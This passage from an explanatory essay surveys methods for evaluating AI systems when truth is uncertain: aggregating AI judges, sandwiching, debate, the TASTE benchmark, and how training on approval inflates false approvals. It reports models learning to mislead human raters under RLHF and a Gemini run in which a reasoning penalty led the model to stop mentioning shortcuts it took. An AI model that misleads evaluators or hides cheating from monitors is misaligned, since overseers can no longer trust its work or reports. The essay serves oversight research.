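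### CARE: separating quality from style

AI judges tend to reward some of the same irrelevant features, such as length or a confident tone. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove such influences, which they call *confounders*, without using labels. Confounders are hidden factors other than quality that push several judges' scores in the same direction.

The version for numerical scores starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows how closely each pair of judges moves together once the other judges are accounted for. It splits this matrix into two parts:

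inverse covariance = *S* − *L*

*S* is mostly zeros and holds direct links between particular judges. A few hidden factors, each affecting many judges, can explain *L*. The method treats the strongest factor in *L* as quality and weights the judges accordingly. A second version, for categories and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then uses three-way patterns among the groups, much as Dawid and Skene's model uses three judges.

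CARE was tested on 12 public datasets with panels of small language models. On all six datasets with numerical scores, it came closer to the human or other reference scores than any of the four alternatives. The largest gain was a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback compared with a majority vote, which is an odd way to combine numerical scores. Compared with a simple average, the reduction was 9%. UltraFeedback's reference scores also come partly from GPT-4, so they may have some of the biases that CARE is meant to remove.

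On five of the six datasets with categories or preferences, the most accurate method was one version of CARE or the other. The choice of version made a big difference. On SHP, a set of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

Judges often accept a wrong answer that is little more than an opening such as "Thought process:", and CARE can reduce this shared bias. In one test, a majority vote accepted 67.4% of the "Thought process:" answers, while CARE accepted none. CARE helped less with answers that were little more than the word "Solution", lowering the acceptance rate from 55.8% to 37.1%.

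CARE separates truth from bias by assuming that quality influences the judges' scores more strongly than any confounder does. The scores alone cannot confirm this assumption. The researchers checked it on their numerical datasets by trying each hidden factor in turn. The strongest factor always gave the best results, but they needed the reference scores to find that out. In a simulation where a confounder dominated, the accuracy of the version for numerical scores fell toward chance. The other version stayed accurate, but the researchers had told it how to group the judges and had used a small labeled sample to identify which factor was quality. Even in the main tests, they chose CARE's settings based on its performance on a labeled 15% of the data.

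Adding a dummy judge that responds only to a known bias is a partial check that needs no labels. In one experiment, a dummy judge that responded only to an answer's length had a weight of 0.74 on the second factor and 0.10 on the first, which suggests that the first factor was not simply length. An evaluator can do the same for any bias that is easy to measure, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

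### Ising models of AI judges

The *Ising model* comes from physics, where it describes how neighboring atoms in a magnet line up. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use it for judges whose votes line up. Each judge has its own tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a *coupling*, a number that is positive if they tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. Let *v*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 otherwise. The log-odds that the true answer is yes are then

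*b*₀ + Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ *b*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second is over pairs of judges, and *b*ⱼₖ is the difference between the pair's coupling when the answer is yes and when it is no. If every pair's coupling is the same in both cases, the second sum is zero, and the correlations affect only the estimated weights and the constant *b*₀.

Ignoring the couplings between judges can reverse a verdict. In an invented example, two of three judges nearly always vote alike but split on one item. The three judges' pattern of votes on that item is 25 times more common when the correct answer is no, so a model that includes the couplings gives yes a probability of 4%. A model that assumes the judges are independent gives yes 97%, even with the correct error rates for every judge.

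The researchers tested the method with six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is faithful to a news article. They estimated the weights and couplings with the same kind of repeated procedure that Dawid and Skene used, on 1,000 to 3,000 items without labels. The table shows how often each method matched the reference labels:

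| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same couplings for yes and no | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, different couplings for yes and no | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are larger than most of CARE's. However, the researchers tuned the method's settings by hand "for best performance", which suggests they looked at labeled results. An evaluator without labels might therefore do worse.

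The Ising method assumes that pairwise couplings describe all the dependence between judges, and that the hidden yes-or-no variable that best explains the votes is the correct answer. With enough judges, we can test the first assumption by checking how well the model fits the votes. If the couplings differ for yes and no, this takes at least six judges, which give 63 independent vote shares for fitting 43 unknowns. Five judges give only as many vote shares as unknowns, so a bad fit can't be detected. Even a good fit doesn't confirm the second assumption, because the hidden variable could just as well be something else that divides the items in two, such as whether a text is long or whether the question is hard.

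The paper's theory shows how much depends on the second assumption. It proves that with some kinds of dependence, a method that assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges vote, while the best possible method makes almost none. In the proof, the judges agree strongly only when the true answer is yes, although sometimes they nearly all vote no. The best method therefore answers yes whenever the judges are nearly unanimous, even when they favor no. Without verified items, an evaluator would have no good reason to overrule the judges this way. The researchers recommend using small labeled validation sets to choose among the models.

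### When these methods are worth using

These methods work best when the sources differ in skill, make mostly random errors, or share a bias that affects only some of them. An evaluator with a dozen human raters can use Dawid and Skene's model to find the careless ones and give the others more weight. The evaluator can also use it to find the most uncertain items, so an expert can look at those first. Errors in the estimated accuracies matter less for these purposes than for a published score.

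The choice of sources matters more than the choice of model for estimating accuracy. Three reviewers who read the invoice program may all overlook the missing leap day. A reviewer, a set of automatic tests and the accountants' monthly totals are better sources because they rely on different information. Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. The small models were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% achieved by a panel of GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

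A more elaborate way of combining votes may not be worth the trouble. Hossain and colleagues built a program that used 100 labeled examples to choose among a plain majority vote and three alternatives, two of them designed for correlated errors. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose the plain majority every time.

None of these methods can correct a bias common to every source. If all the raters prefer confident answers, and the AI judges learned from those raters, confidence will look like quality. A small check by a method that doesn't share the bias can expose it. In the example of the three judges, an evaluator could verify 20 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts this way. The chance that at least one is wrong is 94%, compared with only 2% under the independence model.

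## Testing oversight methods where the truth is withheld from the judge

Researchers can test an oversight method using questions whose answers they know but hide from the judges. The judges use the method to assess an AI system's work on these questions, knowing no more than they would about a question that nobody can answer. The researchers then count the judges' mistakes by comparing their verdicts with the hidden answers.

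Judges can do well on such a test for reasons unrelated to the oversight method. They may already know some of the answers, or the AI system may be right so often that they score well by always believing it.

### Assisted non-experts and weak teachers

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the judges' and that of the experts who supply the answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model, and they did better than unassisted people or the model alone. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that participants had too little time to read in full. Participants said it helped to use tactics such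 as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

*Weak-to-strong training*, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, puts a small model in the place of the human. The small model labels a set of questions, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. They then use the true answers to see whether the larger model has become more accurate than its teacher. The usual measure is

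performance gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time. If the large model reaches 90% when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, or half of the gap. A large model can learn to ignore its teacher's random errors, but it may well copy a blind spot. How far the results apply to human teachers therefore depends on whether people's errors are as easy to copy as a small model's.

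### Did people judge the model, or did they know the answer?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts of Bowman's experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examination had helped people spot the model's mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and each extra message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. They did best when they didn't consult the model at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

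This suggests a simpler explanation for some of the success, which is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-option questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. The person alone scores 60% by guessing the rest. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, more than either scores alone, without the person evaluating anything the model wrote.

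The gain over the model is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, which here is 0.2 × 0.25, or five percentage points. It falls to one point if the model is right 95% of the time, and to zero if the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

People may also talk longer about harder questions, so the transcripts don't prove that the conversations were useless. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the results. On QuALITY, they found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants couldn't have known the QuALITY answers in advance, so the strategy can't explain why they did better than the model on those questions.

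### An experiment with questions people couldn't answer

In their own first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants would know the answers to. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an answer with a probability, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Before chatting, half of them also read two short arguments by the model, one for each option. The researchers had picked each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

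Unaided participants were right 55% of the time. With the model's help they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% the model scored by answering directly. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and only the 69% was significantly below the model's score.

The extended version of the paper gives enough detail to work out how people did when the model was wrong. Each of the 192 participants saw one such case, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. So they had some sense of when to doubt the model, but they usually failed to correct its mistakes.

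Even the 72 successes include some luck. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant seemed to have clicked the wrong option, looked elsewhere for the answer, known it already or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, in which people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A judge who relies on catching contradictions would find little in a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

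Reading both arguments helped where the model was wrong by making people less inclined to move toward its answer, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. But these people's stated probabilities were less accurate overall than the other group's, because confidently deferring to a model that is usually right improves accuracy.

### Twenty minutes of research

A participant with seven minutes and no access to outside sources might be expected to defer. The main experiment therefore gave people more time and a way to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, a participant

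1. gave a probability for each of the two options,
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time",
3. updated the probabilities,
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and
5. gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of six things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help people check that particular answer. GPT-4's answers were right on 36 of the 48 questions, so accepting all of them would have scored 75%. Here is how people did:

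| | With GPT-4's research suggestions | Without | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The suggestions didn't help, and in the first wave they may have done harm. The second wave had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, which may be why the harm disappeared. Despite hours of paid research, neither group did better than someone who simply believed GPT-4.

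The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many who found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 took this as support for its answer. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

An example in the extended version shows how checking can mislead. The question is which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in only one word, so looking up that word in each could settle the question, and GPT-4's first two suggestions were to do this. Two other suggestions were to check wording that both sentences share. Confirming that GPT-4 translated the shared wording correctly doesn't help a participant decide which sentence is better, but it may well make them trust GPT-4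 more.

For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, the researchers asked experts which of its suggestions would probably steer a non-expert toward the correct answer. On average, the experts picked 39% of the suggestions, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. GPT-4 had also produced the wrong answers, so it may have been unable to identify what was worth checking.

These results come from untrained judges, two simple methods and models from 2023. Better models could give better help, but their remaining mistakes will probably also be harder to find. Recchia and colleagues caution that we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their results.

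### What debate has to beat

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early experiments with human judges compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. Judges did better with debate, but a judge who always believed such a consultant would score only 50%. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for the answer it prefers, as it would in real use, so a judge who always believes it scores as well as the system does. This makes open consultancy much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with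 a leading model as open consultant.

With weak AI judges, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Debate helped when the model being judged was wrong but hurt when it was right, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a method makes judges 20 percentage points more accurate on the model's wrong answers and five points less accurate on its right ones. Judges gain 7.5 points overall if half of the answers are wrong and 1.25 points if a quarter are wrong, but lose 3.75 points if 5% are wrong.

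An experimenter can therefore make the same method look useful or harmful by choosing the mix of questions. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers avoids this and lets readers decide how much a missed error matters to them. For a system that gives medical advice, a 20-point gain in accuracy on wrong answers may be well worth some false alarms.

Assistance has helped judges in some experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards (*p* = 0.028). The study controlled for judges who already knew the answers, which avoids the main weakness of Bowman's experiment. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence that the benefit carried over. The percentages in the main result match 38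 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the experiment was probably small. An improvement on people's first beliefs also doesn't by itself show that judges are more accurate with debate than they would be if they believed a good model. As the title indicates, debate did not help weaker AI models acting as judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges. It uses debate to produce the scores that a stronger model learns from, whereas most earlier work used debate to help someone find an answer. The paper also reviews research on *critiques*, in which one model points out flaws in another's work. Critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics also invent problems, so a test of a critic, such as one with planted errors, must also include correct work.

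The same paper describes a 2025 study of four games in which a weaker player oversees a stronger one: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. At the same skill gap, the overseer won most often in debate. But in all four games, the overseer's chances of winning fell as the other player got stronger.

### Letting a debater overrule some human answers

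A debate about a complicated claim can end in a question simple enough for a person to answer. If people predictably get some of those questions wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the argument toward them. In 2025 UK AISI proposed a way to allow for this. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate works like this:

1. Assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly. Nobody has to know which ones.
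2. Before the argument begins, Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may overrule the human answer. The set can contain at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument holds up anyway.

A false claim might win only because people answer some questions wrongly. If the assumption holds, all of those questions fit within Bob's allowance, so he can put them in his set, correct the answers and win.

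But Bob can also replace correct answers, so a true claim needs more than one line of support. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob overrule ten answers. He can then defeat any argument that depends on a single answer, but not 11 arguments that share no questions, because at least one would remain intact. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ten questions.

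In practice, Bob has to work out where people go wrong, and he can allow only for errors that he can describe compactly. He also can't list every possible question. AISI's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The researchers ask Cliff whether Bob may overrule an answer, and they reset Cliff after each question so that earlier questions can't influence his reply. They also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't claim the right to overrule more answers than he is allowed. However, Cliff has to predict, before the debate begins, which questions will matter.

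### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could establish ε by experiment. For many of the questions people would have to answer, there are no true answers to compare theirs with.

Where true answers are available, this is ordinary sampling. Where they aren't, AISI suggests two options in its reply. One is to have larger teams with more expertise spend longer on some of the questions and see how often they reach a different answer. This would reveal errors caused by inattention or lack of skill, but not errors that both groups make.

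The other option is for developers to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results, for instance in AI safety research, and then lower it a little. AISI concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest allowance for human error that still keeps the debates useful, but people's real error rate may be higher than that.

Neither option specifies which questions ε refers to. It could be a fraction of the questions people normally face or of those that come up in debates between trained debaters, and these can be very different. Suppose people get ten of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%, and all ten concern leap years. If a debate about the invoice program consists almost entirely of those ten questions, people will get nearly every question wrong.

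Bob's allowance still protects against false claims here, since he can overrule all ten answers. But he can also overrule them when people answer correctly, so Alice could hardly win any argument about leap years. AISI's post drew a similar, tentative objection that the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob sees the claim before choosing his set, he could overrule every answer that matters.

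Measuring ε on the questions asked in debates avoids that problem, and researchers can estimate the distribution of those questions by observing the trained debaters. But this makes it much harder to justify assuming that people are rarely wrong, because a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to seek out questions that people get wrong. AISI has not decided which distribution to use.

### TASTE, a benchmark whose answers are opinions

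For some tasks, such as judging which of two research proposals is better, researchers have no true answer to withhold. AI systems would have to judge proposals well to take over much of AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion in place of a true answer and measures how well language models predict it.

According to the full paper, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, after which they could revise their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. The answer key for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident about both.

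To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not been in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 50%, although they were then among the best models at working as agents.

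With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. A score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck, or the model may be applying a different standard. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it matched only about four of the other 18, where guessing would match about nine. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that better answered the question, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models scored 17 points higher on the same pairs.

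Nobody carried out the proposed experiments to see which were worthwhile, so the answer key is unverified. If the researchers' errors are independent and equally common, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. If they share a blind spot, they could be right much less often. All ten came through the same two organizations, a fellowship program and a research center, and worked from the same written proposals. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever they were wrong.

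The 77% also depends on how the pairs were selected. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all their revised preferences. Agreement reached 68% only among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, and it rose further when the scores differed by at least two points. So the 77% applies to the pairs that seemed clearest to the people who labeled them, and experts might do little better than chance on the rest.

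The schedule also gave them only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which more time would probably fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and running the experiment could settle some of these. A further 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter, which experiments can't settle.

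Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have scored research judgment against citation counts or the results of experiments. Predicting which experiment will work is a different skill from deciding which is worth running, but the experiment's result can prove the experts wrong.

### Do the results carry over to questions nobody can answer?

The main reason to expect these findings to apply to questions nobody can answer is that judges can't see whether anyone else knows the answer. A person who defers to a confident model on a question about surgery will probably also defer to it on a question that no surgeon could settle. Such habits depend on the judge and the method, so researchers can study them with any question whose answer they know and can withhold from the judge.

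An oversight method's failures in tests are more likely to carry over to harder cases than its successes are. Participants in Recchia's main experiment had 20 minutes per question, internet access and a model that was wrong a quarter of the time, yet they did no better than someone who accepted every answer the model gave. There is little reason to expect the same method to do better on harder questions about a more capable system.

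A success is harder to interpret because questions with known answers aren't a random sample of all questions. Somebody managed to settle them, and the evidence that settled them may also make a good argument easy to recognize. Scores on the X-rays that the radiologists found clear had a similar weakness. Open questions also put the debaters in a different position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that in most debate experiments, the honest debater is simply the one defending the answer labeled correct. On an open question, it's possible that neither debater knows the truth.

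That paper tested debate on subjective questions, which have no correct answer, so it measured persuasiveness instead of accuracy. It found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. This is encouraging if the worry is that models will lie, but not if they are sincerely wrong, because a mistaken model would be most persuasive when defending its mistake.

Methods can also fail to transfer between two settings where the answers are known. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better ways to have a weak model teach a stronger one. They recovered nearly all of the performance gap and beat a team of human researchers. But when Anthropic applied the winning method to a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped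 in the real world*. One failed transfer doesn't discredit such tests, but moving to questions without known answers is a larger step than the one that failed here.

Researchers can make that step smaller by testing a method at several levels of difficulty and with several generations of models. If the method's advantage over believing the model shrinks as tasks get harder and models improve, the advantage will probably be gone by the time people need it. An advantage that holds or grows is much better evidence that the method will keep working than a single good score.

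Researchers can also use questions that are settled only after the judges have assessed them. For example, judges could assess an AI system's written proof of an unsolved conjecture before anyone has translated it into Lean. The researchers don't know the answer at that point either, so they can't choose questions that happen to suit the method. But some proofs will never be translated, and the ones that are may be the easier ones, so the researchers would have to report how many of the judges' verdicts remain unchecked.

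## When training selects for outputs that the labels get wrong

Map assessors can measure an interpreter's error rates once and use them for several maps, because misreading a satellite image doesn't change the forest. Language models do change in response to their raters, because developers train them to produce outputs that people and AI judges approve. Developers also often generate many answers and keep the one with the best rating. Both practices favor right answers, but they also favor wrong answers that the rater can't recognize as wrong.

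### What selection does to an error rate

Suppose a model produces 100 candidate answers, and a reviewer approves the ten that look right. The company then discards the rest.

| | All 100 candidates | The ten approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong but convincing | 5 | 5 |
| Visibly wrong | 90 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 10% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 5% | 50% |
| False approval rate | 5 in 95 (5.3%) | 5 in 5 (100%) |
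| Accuracy after correction with the old rate | 5% | 100% |

Selection raised accuracy from 5% to 50%, but the reviewer would approve every remaining mistake again. The correction for known error rates no longer helps, because the 5.3% error rate was measured on mostly obvious mistakes, which selection has removed.

The accuracy after selection is the reviewer's precision. With sensitivity *s*, false approval rate β and original accuracy θ,

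accuracy after selection = *s*θ / (*s*θ + β(1 − θ))

If half of the candidates had been right, the same reviewer would have produced a set that was 95% right. Selection is therefore most misleading on hard tasks, where right answers are rare. On a task the model can't do at all, every approved answer is wrong, and generating more candidates makes it more likely that the reviewer will approve one. If one attempt in 100 is wrong but convincing, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one.

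Random errors would do less lasting damage than a reviewer's blind spot. If the five false approvals had been random, half the approved set would still be wrong, but a second review would probably catch all five. A model also can't learn to exploit errors that follow no pattern.

Training goes further than filtering because it changes the candidates. Suppose the company trains the model on the ten approved answers, and the convincing style is easier to learn than the subject. The next 100 candidates might include 30 right answers, 60 convincing wrong ones and ten visibly wrong ones. Approval is now 90%, but true accuracy is 30%. The false approval rate has risen to 60 in 70, or 86%. A correction that still uses the old rate estimates accuracy at 89%.

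Experiments are needed to find out which way a real model moves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a *reward model* to predict human ratings, then training a language model to score well with it.

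The researchers trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long stories and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on human judgments of arguments on that task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a story question and ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

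| | False approval rate before training | After training | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare its mistakes on the same questions. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some written after training passed all three to five tests. Models trained on true correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less often.

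In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious problem they found in the code behind the story results. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore hardly make the answers more accurate, but it could make the arguments more persuasive.

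Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original fall.

They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

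The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. They are more relevant to scalable oversight, where the judge may well lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. The repeat experiment with full stories is encouraging for cases where the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognize it.

### Penalizing what a model admits

Many developers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

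Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the terms would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many, while those it did mention would have fallen only slightly, from 89 to 80.

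In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Both runs were small, and neither produced a released model. Cheng also points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect could be weaker in other models.

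The written reasoning was useful evidence because training did not reward the model for changing it. After the penalty, a transcript with no mention of cheating could mean either that the model hadn't cheated or that it had stopped mentioning when it did.

### A fixed judge and changing agents

A new version of a system can make mistakes that are harder for a given judge to detect, even when the system wasn't trained on that judge's verdicts. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured this with 35 public versions of a coding agent, built on the same simple software but mostly running different language models. Each version had tried to fix the same 250 software faults. Three AI judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each fault report and proposed fix without running any code. The reference label was whether the fix passed the project's tests.

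The typical false approval rate was 66% for two of the judges and 40% for GPT-6 Sol, but it varied widely between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 7.5% of one agent's failed fixes and 95% of another's. The judges approved failed fixes more often when they came from better agents. Among failures on the same task, the correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' false approvals averaged 0.82. False approval rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half.

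Li then measured each judge's error rates on the old version of an agent and used them to correct the new version's score, as many evaluators would. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions and three judges, the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error in the measured difference between versions rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

As in Fiedler's tests, the correction divides any change in the judge's error rates by *s* − β. The judges' median values of *s* − β were only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by them makes an error about three to five times larger. The division also amplifies sampling noise, but noise alone doesn't explain the result. In simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

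The uncorrected verdicts were better, but they made evaluators too confident. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a statistically significant improvement that the tests could not confirm. One upgrade lowered the tested success rate by 0.4 points, but two of the judges estimated gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. No judge found a significant improvement where the tests showed a significant decline, or the reverse.

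The ranking did reverse in a separate test on customer service. GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks when graded by the final state of the shop's database, but 17.8 points above it when graded by GPT-6 Sol. The shop's policy prohibited agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this constantly, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude conversations that the database score counted as successes. GPT-6 Sol may have been right under the policy, which the database score ignores. The developer has to decide which standard matters before calibrating anything.

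These results don't show that training caused the errors, because the agents differed in many ways. The tests can also be wrong. Another AI model disputed the tests' verdicts on 23% of a sample of failures that most of the judges had approved. But it disputed them no more often for the better agents, so mislabeled failures probably don't explain the trend. Showing the judges the agent's own closing message did not measurably increase false approvals, so persuasive summaries don't explain it either. Li found a similar trend in eight versions of a different coding agent on the same faults.

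### Four reasons to expect hidden errors in AI-made research

The stakes are higher when AI systems do the research that will decide whether the next system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. The paper's abstract gives four reasons why errors would be harder to find than in human research:

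- Training on approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not look for.
- Some arguments may be impossible for people to follow.
- AI systems share training data, methods and sometimes the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so their errors coincide more.

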